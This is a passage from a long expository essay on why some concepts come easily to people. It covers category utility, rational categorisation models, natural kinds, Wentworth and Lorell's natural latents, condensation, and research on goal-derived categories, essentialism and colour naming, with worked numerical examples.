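Here P(c) is the share of all things that belong to category c, P(f) is the share of all things with feature f, and P(f|c) is the share of the category's members with that feature. The squares come from supposing that a person guesses each feature as often as it occurs. If half of all things bark, she guesses "it barks" half of the time, and the probability that she makes that guess and is right is 0.5 × 0.5. The sum of the squares is the number of features she can expect to guess correctly. The difference in brackets is how many more she can expect to guess correctly when she knows the category, and multiplying by P(c) lowers the score of categories that rarely apply.

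Take four dogs that bark and four balls that are round. Without categories, Σ P(f)² is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

| Group | P(c) | Σ P(f\|c)² | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight things | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The four dogs | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Two of the dogs | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Two dogs and two balls | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Knowing that a thing belongs to the group of all eight doesn't help predict whether it barks. A pair of dogs predicts barking perfectly but applies half as often as the group of four. The mixed group helps no more than having no categories.

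Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining basic categories*, report that the measure correctly predicted the basic level in data from both natural and artificial hierarchies. The artificial hierarchies matter most here because people have no everyday names or uses for the things in them. For example, Corter, Gluck and Bower, in *Basic Levels in Hierarchically Structured Categories*, used fictitious diseases to test whether the pattern of features could produce a basic level by itself. Corter and Gluck conclude that children learn basic-level categories early, and languages have convenient names for them, because those categories are the most useful, rather than the reverse.

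Other researchers derive the basic level directly from compression. *Rational Categories* treats the best classification of a set of items as the one that gives the shortest description of how similar they are to one another. However, none of this shows how infants learn kinds from features. Rosch warns in *Principles of Categorization* that her principles concern how categories form in a culture, not how children acquire them.

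### Sorting things one at a time

An infant can't compare every possible way of grouping the things she will ever see. She meets them one at a time and has to group each as it comes. The psychologist John Anderson proposed a way to do this in his rational model of categorisation, published in 1990 and 1991. The model aims to predict the unseen features of new things. It assumes that each thing belongs to exactly one category and that features vary independently of each other within a category. It also stores a single grouping and updates it with each new example, whereas an ideal learner would track every possible grouping.

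For each new thing, the model calculates a weight for each existing category and for a new one. An existing category gets more weight if it has many members and if their features match those of the new thing. In a simple version, an existing category's weight starts as its number of members, and a new category's weight starts as 1. The model then multiplies each weight by a probability for each feature, which is (m + 1)/(n + 2) if m of the category's n members match the new thing on that feature, and 1/2 for a new category.

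Suppose the model has already sorted the four dogs and four balls, and is now given something that barks and isn't round. The dogs score 4 × 5/6 × 5/6, or about 2.78. The balls score 4 × 1/6 × 1/6, or about 0.11, and a new category scores 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. Dividing each score by the total gives the dogs a probability of about 88%. If the model also records whether things have leaves and roots, which none of the first eight had, and is then given a plant with both, the same calculation gives a new category a probability of about 67%. The number of kinds therefore doesn't have to be set in advance. The model can also get stuck with a poor early grouping, so the order of the examples affects what it learns.

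*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) builds on Anderson's assumptions, but its goal is closer to category utility. It proposes that people learn the categories that have the most mutual information with the features of what they experience, meaning those that most reduce uncertainty about the features. In the example, dividing the eight things into dogs and balls provides one bit of information, enough to tell whether a thing barks or is round, while dividing them into two groups that are each half dogs and half balls provides none.

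### Which features count

In all of these calculations, somebody has already chosen the features. Nelson Goodman, who invented "grue", argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that without such a choice, similarity means almost nothing. If every possible grouping of the four dogs and four balls counts as a property, there are 2^8 = 256 properties. Any two of the eight things share exactly 2^6 = 64 of these, so two dogs are no more alike than a dog and a ball. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made a similar point to psychologists in 1985, noting that plums and lawnmowers have endless properties in common, such as weighing less than 10,000 kilograms, or less than 10,001. They concluded that people need some theory of what matters before they can tell which things are alike.

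Small changes to the list of features can change which category scores highest. Suppose that two of the four dogs are poodles, and add curly hair to the features. The group of dogs now has a category utility of 0.34 and the group of poodles 0.36, so "poodle" becomes the better category. If the learner also counts the absence of each feature as a feature, the group of dogs again scores higher, by 0.44 to 0.34. Something similar happens to experts. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts used specific names in their own field as often as basic-level ones, and identified things just as quickly at the specific level. This fits the empiricist view, because it suggests that the basic level shifts as people learn more features. But it also confirms that a measure like category utility can't identify the right kinds until something determines which features to count.

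A similar problem arises for compression in general, since the length of a description depends on the language used to write it. However, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) note in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* that two general-purpose measures of how much information a concept contains can differ by at most a fixed amount. A learner whose language had "grue" as a basic word would need a longer description to define "green", but with enough data the extra length would hardly matter. A toddler generalises from only a few examples, though, and the extra length can easily outweigh those. Rule and Piantadosi acknowledge that the choice of language matters in practice.

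Some bias must therefore come before any learning. Empiricists mostly accept this, but they reply that a bias is not a concept. Newborns look longer at edges and moving things, but being drawn to a ball's movement doesn't mean they represent the ball. Learners can also acquire further biases as they learn. Charles Kemp, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum showed in 2010 how a learner that has solved several related problems about causes can work out what they have in common, and then solve the next one from a few observations. Children may learn biases about what names refer to in much the same way.

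*The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* (Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum, 2018) gives a good example of a starting bias that looks little like the structure it helps a learner find. An earlier model could discover that animals are best arranged as a tree only because its designers had given it a list of forms to choose from, including trees, rings and chains. Lake and colleagues' model has no such list. It can link groups of animals in any pattern, and it searches for the one that best fits the animals' features, with a fixed penalty for each link. From 33 animals and 102 features, it found an arrangement similar to the earlier model's, with no built-in idea of a tree. But the researchers supplied the features, such as "has lungs" and "is warm-blooded", and set the penalty by hand. The result therefore supports the reply on how kinds are organised, but not on where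 their features come from.

For objects, the distinction between a bias and a concept is less clear. A tendency to group whatever moves together is very close to the cohesion rule that Spelke attributes to infants, and she could call it part of the object system. But the same tendency would group a flock of birds or the spots of light from a mirror ball, and it doesn't include the expectation that things are solid or continue to exist when hidden. If infants have those expectations before they have seen objects behave that way, the empiricist reply fails for objects.

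### Whether anyone can learn a basic concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this debate rests on a mistake, because nobody can learn a basic concept from experience. He reasoned that to learn a concept, people must form and test a hypothesis about it. If an experimenter uses "dax" for anything green or triangular, a participant who works this out must already have been able to think "green or triangular", so she has learned only what the word means. If a concept can't be built from simpler ones, she can't form the hypothesis unless she already has the concept. Fodor thought that nearly every concept with its own word was of this kind, and he accepted that the concept of a carburettor must therefore be innate.

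Rule and Piantadosi reply that a concept may have parts that aren't concepts. A computer, for example, stores a letter in a text file as a string of bits, which are not themselves letters. If the mind is a computation, as Fodor himself believed, then "dog" must consist of simpler computations, and a learner can form hypotheses from those. In the video example, the learner builds a concept of a ball by combining patches and movements, none of which is a concept of a ball.

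Fodor could answer that the learner could always build that combination, so it has gained nothing new. Rule and Piantadosi accept this for a mind with unlimited memory, but actual minds have strict limits. Suppose a mind can combine only five symbols at once. It can't form a thought that requires six. If it stores two groups of three as new symbols, the same thought requires only two. Goodman and colleagues describe concept learning in much the same way. Each new concept makes some later thoughts simpler, which changes which concepts the learner is likely to form next.

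Rule and Piantadosi also reject the assumption that people either have a concept or lack it. They measure how much of a concept a learner possesses as T − R, where T is all the information needed to specify the concept and R is the part the learner must still get from outside. They illustrate this with a word processor and the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits. With an ordinary keyboard, the user must supply nearly all of them. If the program instead has 19 unlabelled buttons that each insert one chapter, the user only has to supply the right order, which takes about 57 bits, so the program already possesses almost the whole book.

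By this measure, the child who heard a new word for some of her twenty toys needed 20 bits to pick out the right group. If she needed only four examples, she already had 16 of those bits. The measure doesn't show whether they came from her genes or from two years of looking at things. Rule and Piantadosi say their proposal is compatible with built-in systems for representing objects. They have a good answer to Fodor, who argued from the logic of learning, but their argument does not affect Spelke's case, which rests on experiments with infants.

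## The view that the world itself favours certain latents

The third explanation of intuitive latents starts from the fact that learning from patterns works only if the world contains patterns to learn. If the world itself is divided into objects and kinds, good learners might all end up with the concepts "ball" and "dog", whatever biases they began with.

### Natural kinds and natural abstractions

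Many philosophers hold that some groupings exist whether or not anyone names them. John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), observed that white things need share nothing except their whiteness, whereas chemists could study phosphorus for generations and keep finding properties that all samples share. Philosophers call groupings like phosphorus natural kinds. Dogs are a harder case because it is difficult to name a property that all dogs and only dogs have. Richard Boyd proposed that a kind can be a loose cluster of properties that some causal process holds together. In dogs, shared ancestry and interbreeding keep fur, barking and wet noses together. John Dupré and others think there are more natural kinds than people have concepts for, so a cook and a botanist can sort the same plants differently and both follow real divisions.

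Natural kinds would explain why the concept "dog" is useful to learn. But accounts of natural kinds rely on words like "similar" and "cluster", and Goodman's argument about similarity applies here too, because somebody has to choose which features to compare. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth starts instead from the information about a system that matters far away from it. A litre of water contains more than 10^25 molecules, but someone across the kitchen who wants to know if it is hot enough for tea needs only its temperature. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that most systems have short summaries like this, which many sorts of mind will share.

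The 2021 version quoted on LessWrong makes the very strong claim that these summaries are "exactly" the concepts people typically use. Elsewhere, Wentworth claims this only for most human concepts. He adds that short summaries must be common, or science could not work the way it does. That is a good reason to think useful summaries exist, but a much weaker reason to expect different minds to settle on the same ones, since two sciences could summarise one system in different and equally useful ways.

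### Two conditions on a summary

Wentworth and David Lorell have since turned the idea into mathematics. Their March 2024 post, *Natural Latents*, illustrates it with two drawings. One person covers a sheet of paper with random green and purple lines. She copies only the green lines onto a second sheet and gives it to a friend, who adds new random purple lines. Someone who has seen the first picture and wants to predict the second should remember only the green lines, because they are exactly what the two pictures share.

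Their September 2025 paper, also called *Natural Latents*, makes this exact. Divide the observables into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is a mediator if the parts are independent of each other given its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

A latent Λ is a redund if each part alone determines its value, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A latent that meets both conditions over the same parts is a natural latent. The definitions extend to any number of parts.

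A die's bias is a mediator between its rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from another. The colour of a bicycle is a redund over small patches of a photograph of it, since any patch is enough to work out the colour. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is both. Well-separated chunks of the gas all have the same temperature, and once you know it, the molecules in one chunk carry almost no information about those in another.

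The smallest case has two parts that share one bit. Let S, N₁ and N₂ be independent fair coin flips. The first part consists of S and N₁, and the second consists of S and N₂, so S is the shared bit, and N₁ and N₂ are noise.

| Latent | Mediator? | Redund? |
|---|---|---|
| S | Yes | Yes |
| S together with N₁ | Yes | No, because the second part does not reveal N₁ |
| A constant | No, because the parts still share S | Yes |
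| N₁ alone | No | No |

Only the shared bit is natural. A latent that also includes one part's noise still accounts for everything the parts have in common, but it contains something the other part lacks. A constant can be worked out from either part, because it never changes, but it explains none of what the parts have in common.

### Why a mediator determines a redund

In the table, someone who knows the value of either mediator can work out the value of either redund. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this always holds when the mediator and the redund are defined over the same parts.

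The exact version has a short proof. Let Λ be a mediator and R a redund, and hold Λ at one of its values. The two parts are then independent, so anything that depends only on X₁ is independent of anything that depends only on X₂. R is a function of X₁ and a function of X₂, so it must be independent of itself. Only a quantity with a single possible value can be independent of itself, so each value of Λ leaves one possible value for R. Λ therefore determines R. An earlier post, *Natural Latents*, compares the mediator to a pipe between the parts. Information present at both ends must have gone through the pipe, so someone inspecting the pipe would find it.

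A natural latent is a redund, so every other mediator determines it. It is therefore the smallest summary that accounts for everything the parts share. It is also a mediator, so it determines every other redund and is the largest summary that can be learned from each part alone. If two latents are both natural over the same parts, each determines the other, so they can differ only in how they express the information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

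These results suggest why a mind might use natural latents. A mind that has little memory and does not know in advance what it will need to predict would benefit from keeping the smallest sufficient summary. That summary also suits communication, because people can learn it from different examples.

### What two minds can guarantee

The paper applies the theorem to two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. It assumes that they make the same predictions about the two observables, though they may disagree about other things, and that they divide those observables into the same two parts. It also assumes that each agent uses a latent that mediates between the parts, meaning that it fully explains how the parts are related. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

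The "if" follows directly from the theorem. For the "only if", suppose Bob uses the whole of X₁ as his latent, which is allowed because X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so Alice's latent must also be a function of X₂, which makes it a redund by definition.

Bob's laziness also shows how weak the guarantee is. If X₁ is a frame of video, then "the ball is red" is a function of his latent, but he may have no practical way to compute it. The guarantee holds in only one direction, since Bob's latent can contain any amount of detail that Alice's lacks.

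The theorem also does not solve the two philosophical puzzles about rabbits and emeralds. People who project "green" and people who project "grue" make different predictions, so they do not meet the first assumption. Quine's rabbit and its undetached parts are always present together, so they are the same latent written in two ways when the task is to predict where rabbits will turn up. The theorem leaves out the difference that interested Quine, but it does give a reason why that difference seldom matters in practice.

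### When the conditions hold only roughly

Exact natural latents are rare. Suppose that two fair bits agree 90% of the time. For a redund, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must be equal in every case that can occur. All four combinations of the bits can occur, so f₁(0) and f₁(1) must both equal f₂(0) and f₂(1). The only redund is therefore a constant. A constant does not mediate, because the bits are correlated, so no exact natural latent exists for these bits.

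In general, an exact natural latent exists only if the parts obey some strict constraint, such as having the same first bit, and are independent apart from that. Everyday cases depend on approximation, so Wentworth and Lorell measure by how many bits a latent misses each condition. For redundancy, the error is the conditional entropy H(Λ | X), the average uncertainty about the latent that remains for someone who knows one part. If the first of the two correlated bits serves as the latent, it mediates perfectly, but someone who sees only the second bit is left with

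−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

of uncertainty about it. That is nearly half of what there was to know. A constant has no redundancy error but misses mediation by the other 0.53 bits, which is the information that the two bits share.

The paper's own example does much better. Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two medians almost always match. They are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%, and in that range the median is close to a fair coin flip. Someone who has only the second batch therefore has roughly 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the first median (0.058 by exact calculation).

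The theorem still holds with errors like this one. A mediator determines a redund to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so it determines Carol's median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

Whether there is a natural latent can depend on the choice of parts. If the parts are three single flips of Carol's coin, there is no natural latent, even approximately, because one flip reveals so little about the bias. But if they are the first 500 and the last 500 of a thousand flips, either part gives a good estimate of the bias, which is then an approximate natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell let the agents agree on the parts rather than deriving them. The theory therefore needs a choice of parts, much as the theories of similarity need a choice of features, although in many physical examples a wide range of choices leads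 to the same latent.

Two further gaps concern approximation. A coin's bias is not strictly a function of the flips, because no finite number of flips determines it exactly. The post *Natural Latents*, which accompanied the 2025 paper, announced a proof that whenever a looser latent like this is approximately natural, a strict one exists too. An update withdrew the claim because the proof had a fatal flaw, leaving the problem open.

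The other gap is in the assumption of equal predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, June 2024) gives a counterexample. Alice and Bob each expect to see two strings of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the second string will copy the first, but gives a chance of 1 in 2^50 that they are unrelated. Bob's beliefs are the reverse. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit string and Bob's is empty. Seeing a single pair of strings would bring them into agreement, so the counterexample is less worrying for minds that share plenty of experience.

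### A ball at two moments

For a ball, the parts can be two views of it, one before lunch and one after. Its size, colour and roundness are approximately a redund, since either view reveals them. They also mediate, because to someone who already knows them, the ball's place on the carpet before lunch gives almost no clue to its place after lunch. If the views are only a tenth of a second apart, the ball's position and velocity carry over too, so the natural latent has to include its path.

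While the ball is behind the sofa, the light reveals nothing about it, so if that moment is one of the parts, the ball's colour is no longer a redund. The 2024 post *Natural Latents* mentions a weaker form of redundancy that fits this case better. It requires only that the latent can be worked out while ignoring any one part. Given views from before, during and after the ball's disappearance, someone could ignore any one of them and still recover the ball's colour from the rest. The weaker condition gives looser error bounds.

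A rigid object also has a natural latent across space. The post uses a wooden chair as its example, but a ball works the same way. Anyone who knows a ball's shape, and the position and orientation of one piece, knows roughly where all the other pieces are. Given the position and orientation of the whole ball, the small vibrations of its pieces are more or less independent. In this account, a thing is a rigid object because its shape is a natural latent over time, and its position and orientation are a natural latent over its pieces at each moment.

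When either latent disappears, there is no longer a reason to treat the thing as one object. An ice cube loses both when it melts. Infants' difficulty in tracking poured sand fits this, since the grains do not share one position and orientation. The two latents correspond well to Spelke's rules of cohesion and continuity. They don't explain solidity or contact, which concern how one body affects another, so they capture only part of the object concept that infants seem to have.

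### Dogs as a kind

For the concept "dog", Wentworth and Lorell use large random sets of dogs as the parts, with perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 dogs in each. Any such set gives a good estimate of what dogs are generally like, whereas a single dog may have only three legs. Given those general properties, the dogs in one set reveal almost nothing more about the dogs in another. Closely related dogs are an exception, but most pairs are not closely related.

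A second natural latent is whether a particular animal is a dog. The parts here are the animal's features. Its face, bark, fur or genome would each be enough to tell us whether it is a dog, and many of its features become roughly independent once we know the answer.

This looks circular, because someone has to know which animals are dogs before collecting sets of them. According to the post, ordinary clustering programs have the same circularity and handle it by starting from a guess. They assign each animal to the cluster it fits best, recalculate what each cluster is like, and repeat until nothing changes. Similarly, two equations that define x in terms of y and y in terms of x can have a definite solution, if the second does not merely restate the first. Clustering usually has a few stable solutions, and repeated runs mostly find the same ones.

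A commenter on the post replied that the choice of features is circular too, since people know to look at fur and barking only because they already know about dogs. Wentworth conceded that this is a separate problem, but he expects learners to find much the same clusters whatever features they use, as long as the features are varied. That is plausible for dogs, which differ from cats in thousands of ways. But Goodman's argument still applies if anything can count as a feature, so there must be some restriction on which features a learner uses.

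A toddler could not have estimated this latent properly either, because she has not met a thousand dogs. According to the post, it is an open question why people benefit from organising their thoughts around a latent whose value they mostly don't know.

### Kinds within kinds

Dogs also come in breeds, and a single natural latent represents breeds poorly. Suppose two poodles and a spaniel share one bit, A, the poodles share another bit, B, and each dog has one bit of noise. No exact natural latent exists over all three dogs, because a mediator must contain B, which the poodles share, but B can't be recovered from the spaniel. Under the weaker form of redundancy, the pair (A, B) is a natural latent, but it combines what all the dogs share with what only the poodles share.

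Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation keeps them separate. Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025), which introduced the theory to LessWrong readers, describes its goals as similar to Wentworth's, since both theories aim to explain how a mind should posit latents. In condensation, each latent is labelled with the observables it helps to explain. Every group of observables has a score, which is the total size of all the latents that help to explain anything in the group. The score can never be smaller than the amount of information in the group, and the best models come as close to that minimum as possible for every group at once.

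In the example, the best model assigns A to all three dogs, B to the two poodles and each bit of noise to its own dog. The spaniel's score is then 2 bits, exactly the amount of information it contains. An ordinary compressed file would store everything in one 5-bit latent, so someone interested only in the spaniel would have to unpack all 5 bits. In a follow-up post, *condensation and relevance*, Demski says that compression mixes information together, whereas condensation sorts it into separate pieces.

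Eisenstat also proves that if two models both have perfect scores, then each latent, taken together with the more general ones above it, is a function of the corresponding latents in the other model. Two such models that agree about "poodle" therefore also agree about "dog". Natural latents are the special case of condensation in which the only shared latent belongs to every part. This makes condensation the better account of kinds, but its scores are harder to check by eye than Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions, and imperfect scores let information leak between neighbouring concepts.

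Other definitions pick out different structures, so "the latents that the world favours" is not yet one well-defined set. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, treats pieces of information as concepts if each piece can be recovered from the others, and prefers divisions of experience that add little repetition. Two independent fair bits and a third that is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match satisfy Hu's recovery condition, because any two of them determine the third. But no exact natural latent exists over the three.

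### Are natural latents intuitive?

*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* conjectures that natural latents are a subset of intuitive ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis does not require this. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, summarise the hypothesis as a set of separate claims and stress that people need not use every natural abstraction. They add that, on this view, people who encounter what a new abstraction describes will learn the abstraction, unless it is too complex for the human brain.

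The conjecture fails if it covers every natural latent. Many video games contain a random-number generator that updates a hidden number by a fixed rule. If the rule is reversible, the number at any moment determines the number at every other moment, so the starting value is an exact natural latent over time, even though no player would think of it.

Temperature is a more interesting exception because it is the standard example of a natural latent and people can feel warmth directly. Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey's *When Heat and Temperature Were One* (1983) examines the work of a group of seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence who had thermometers but used a single concept for both how hot a thing is and how much heat it contains. A bath of warm water contains far more heat than a cup of boiling water, though the cup is hotter. The distinction became clear only in the eighteenth century,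 through the work of Joseph Black.

They had some excuse for not distinguishing temperature from energy. In a sealed container of one gas, average energy determines temperature and vice versa, so they are the same natural latent. Across different materials, one no longer determines the other. Iron and water left in contact reach the same temperature, but a kilogram of water takes up much more heat per degree than a kilogram of iron. Nobody would need two concepts until they had compared such cases carefully. The example still counts against the conjecture. Although children now learn the word "temperature" early, the concept did not come easily even to people who measured it for a living.

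People also find some latents intuitive that the world does not favour. Many think that a moving object carries an internal force, or impetus, which keeps it moving until the force runs out. In 1980 Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green asked students to draw the path of a ball shot out of a curved tube, and many drew it continuing to curve. The idea is partly right, because a ball's speed now helps predict its speed a moment later. But a "curved impetus" is not a redund over the ball's later states, which reveal only its position and motion, and it adds nothing to predictions made from those. Impetus is still intuitive, as medieval scholars developed it into a serious theory.

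Hidden essences are a less clear case. Children and adults tend to assume that all dogs have an inner nature that makes them dogs. If this nature is one ingredient that every dog has in full, there is no obvious biological candidate for it, and individual dogs could not all reveal it. If the assumption is only that dogs share many properties nobody has noticed yet, people are right, and they have a vague idea of the same latent that includes the consensus dog genome.

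The natural latents that people find easy seem to have other properties in common. *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, a 2025 post, suggests that people easily understand variables that change continuously, smoothly and slowly, and that do not have countless separate parts. A ball's position fits this description, unlike the game's hidden number. "Slowly" here means slowly for a person, so this restriction makes the conjecture more believable by making it depend on the human observer again.

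### Criticism and replies

The most detailed published critique comes from Chan, Lang and Jenner, who also wrote formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results. They criticised the project's progress, methods and relevance to AI alignment, and doubted that its theoretical approach was a good way to find out whether different minds converge. Wentworth largely accepted that some key claims lacked theoretical support. In particular, he had assumed from physics that distant parts of a system would share little information, and he agreed that this is arguably untrue in general.

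The critique appeared in March 2023, before the first work on natural latents. The 2025 theorem addresses part of it, since the theorem has explicit assumptions and exact error terms. The empirical doubt remains, because the theorem's examples are coins, dice and idealised gases, and the treatment of chairs and dogs rests on informal argument. Few people are available to do more. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

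Other critics think that abstractions depend on the observer. Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) acknowledges that much of its content overlaps with an earlier post that argued this. Wentworth and Lorell agree that minds will not all use the same abstractions. Their 2024 post *Natural Latents* claims only that the environment provides a fairly small number of distinct options, and that minds choose among these instead of drawing boundaries wherever they like.

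They apply the same reasoning to social conventions such as laws. People invent laws and can change them, but an alien who studied a country would find the same laws in how its police, courts and citizens behave, and could not change them by describing them differently. The alien could likewise find "Tuesday" in any office or school timetable. An alien with no interest in the working week might still never use the concept.

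## The view that language and practical needs shape concepts

The world may contain far more latents than anyone has a use for. The fourth explanation of intuitive latents is that a concept comes easily because it helps people get things done and talk to one another. This would also answer Goodman's argument about similarity, since people's purposes could determine which features they compare.

### Things to save from a fire

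People sometimes group things to serve a goal. *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) gives the example of things to save from a burning house, which might include the children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket. Barsalou defines an ad hoc category as one that most people rarely think of and that cuts across the correlations between properties on which ordinary categories are based. An animal with feathers probably flies and builds nests, but knowing that a thing is worth saving from a fire barely helps predict whether it breathes or plays music. The dog has far more in common with a fox in the garden than with the stereo. Category utility, which favoured the four dogs over a mixture of dogs and balls, would give the things to save a low score.

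Barsalou asked whether people treat all members of an ad hoc category as equally good examples of it. In his first experiment, people received six items for each of eight categories, including "ways to make friends" and "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia". They picked out the members, then ranked all six items by how good a member each was. Over several experiments, Barsalou found that ad hoc categories have better and worse members just as clearly as fruit and furniture do. The difference was in memory, since "oak" readily brings "tree" to mind, but a stereo doesn't normally bring house fires to mind.

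In 1985 Barsalou reported that the best example of a goal-derived category is often the member that best serves the goal, even if it is unlike the other members. The best example of a food to eat on a diet has almost no calories, although most diet foods have some. The goal therefore determines which feature matters and what value of that feature is ideal.

These categories show that people can form a group without correlated features. They are weaker evidence about where "dog" comes from, because the person in the burning house already has the concepts of a dog and a stereo and only regroups them to suit a goal. "Things to save from a fire" also lacks most of the four signs of an easy concept, since it appears late and has no name of its own. Barsalou suggests that ad hoc categories may become well established if people use them often. A family that camps every summer may find "camping gear"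 as easy to think about as furniture.

### Concepts that explain

People also want to understand why things happen. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, who made the point about plums and lawnmowers, described a party guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed. The other guests conclude that he is drunk. They probably hadn't stored "jumps into pools in clothes" as a feature of drunk people, but drunkenness would explain what he did. On this theory-based view, each concept belongs to a small theory of how part of the world works.

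Hampton et al. give two examples of the view in *Feature Integration*. A thing may be a chair because its designer intended it for sitting, and a creature may be a tiger because something in its cells causes it to look and behave like one. They add that physical appearance still affects how people classify both kinds of thing.

*Are There Kinds of Concepts?* (Medin, Lynch and Solomon, 2000) describes a study in which Barton and Komatsu asked people about a goat with altered chromosomes, a female goat that gave no milk, a tyre not made of rubber and a tyre that could not roll. Changes to molecular structure mattered more in judging whether something was still a goat, and changes to function mattered more in judging whether it was still a tyre. Woo-kyoung Ahn later proposed that both patterns arise because a feature matters more if it causes the others. In her tests with invented categories,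 people treated function as more essential when it caused composition, and composition as more essential when it caused function, whether the category was natural or artificial.

Ahn's rule is a more specific answer to Goodman than "people's purposes", because it predicts which features people will weigh most. But a child can apply it only if she already has some features to link and some idea of what causes what. The rule therefore best explains how people refine concepts they have already begun to form.

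### The hidden nature of an animal

Susan Gelman, a developmental psychologist at the University of Michigan, has argued that children hold one such theory about animals from an early age. They assume that a hidden essence causes an animal's typical features, though they may not know what it is. A child who assumes that dogs share an essence has a reason to expect that what she learns about one dog will be true of others. This would help explain how people learn so much about a kind from a few members.

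*Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* describes one of the best-known experiments, by Gelman and Henry Wellman. Preschool children who heard about a kangaroo adopted by goats consistently said it would be good at hopping rather than climbing. *Illusory Essences* reports that children also expect an animal raised by another species to prefer the food of its biological parents, and deny that painting stripes on a horse makes it a zebra. According to *Young Children’s Inductive Inferences Within Animals*, many four- and five-year-olds think that someone who receives a transplanted heart will start to behave like the donor.

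Gelman and Ellen Markman tested whether children infer hidden properties from appearance or from kind. In an example from *Inductive generalization with familiar categories*, children decided whether a brown squirrel shared a hidden property with a similar-looking brown rabbit or a different-looking grey squirrel. Preschool children chose the other squirrel more often than chance. However, the experimenters had named the animals, so the children heard the same word for both squirrels. Vladimir Sloutsky and Anna Fisher argue that a shared word is another similarity between two things, so children could choose the squirrel without any belief about its insides. They also question whether the pictures were as misleading as Gelman and Markman intended. According to *Ontological Constraints in Children's Inductive Inferences*, they hold that children don't use knowledge of categories in such inferences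 until they are about six.

The kangaroo story has a similar weakness, because a child who knows that kangaroos hop would give the same answer. The painted horse is harder to explain by appearance or by a shared word, since the animal looks like a zebra. This case shows that children don't think appearance settles what kind of animal something is, but it doesn't show that they have a definite idea of what does.

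Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, tested whether children assume an essence whenever they learn about a kind. They told 240 American children aged four to nine about an invented group of people, using general statements of the same form as "Boys like blue". Some children heard about biological properties and others about cultural ones. All the children thought the properties were more than accidents. The four- and five-year-olds attributed them to upbringing, while older children chose upbringing or an inner nature depending on the type of property. Children therefore seem to expect a reason why members of a kind are alike, but do not always assume that it lies inside them. This result concerns social groups, so children could still treat animals as a special case.

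Adults don't consistently name things by their essences either. The psychologist Barbara Malt found in 1994 that people think tea contains a higher proportion of H₂O than swamp water does, but call only the swamp water "water". A liquid's name depends on its use and source as well as its composition.

### What a vocabulary costs

Other researchers have looked for signs that practical needs shape vocabularies. Having more colour words lets speakers describe a coat more precisely, but the words are harder to learn and remember. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) describes this trade-off mathematically.

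In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener uses the word to work out the colour. U is the colour. M is the speaker's meaning, which is a set of probabilities over colours because nobody has a perfectly exact shade in mind. W is the word. I(M;W) is the mutual information between the meaning and the word, the number of bits that the word carries about what the speaker means. This is the complexity of the vocabulary. I(W;U) is the number of bits that the word gives the listener about the colour, which is the vocabulary's accuracy. An efficient vocabulary minimises

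I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

where β sets how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth.

Suppose there are only four meanings, light red, dark red, light blue and dark blue, and all four are equally likely. A vocabulary with a separate word for each has a complexity of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If there are two words and each covers two meanings, the complexity is 1 bit, because a word only narrows four possibilities to two. A single word for all four has a complexity of 0 bits.

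Accuracy depends on how exact the meanings are. If they were perfectly exact, accuracy would equal complexity, and four words would be best whenever β was above 1. Suppose instead that a speaker who means light red gives it a probability of 3/4 and dark red 1/4, and that the other meanings are blurred in the same way. Even with four words, the listener then still has −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty, so the accuracy is 1.19 bits.

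| Vocabulary | Complexity I(M;W) | Accuracy I(W;U) | Score when β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Red" and "blue" | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| "Light" and "dark" | 1 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.19 | −0.38 |

"Red" and "blue" have the lowest score, which is the best. "Light" and "dark" are just as complex but give the listener little information, because they divide the colours where speakers are unsure. Using four words adds one more bit of complexity but only 0.19 bits of accuracy, so four words score better than "red" and "blue" only if β is above about 5.3. The formula therefore favours words that group similar colours, and β influences how many words there are.

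### Colour words in more than a hundred languages

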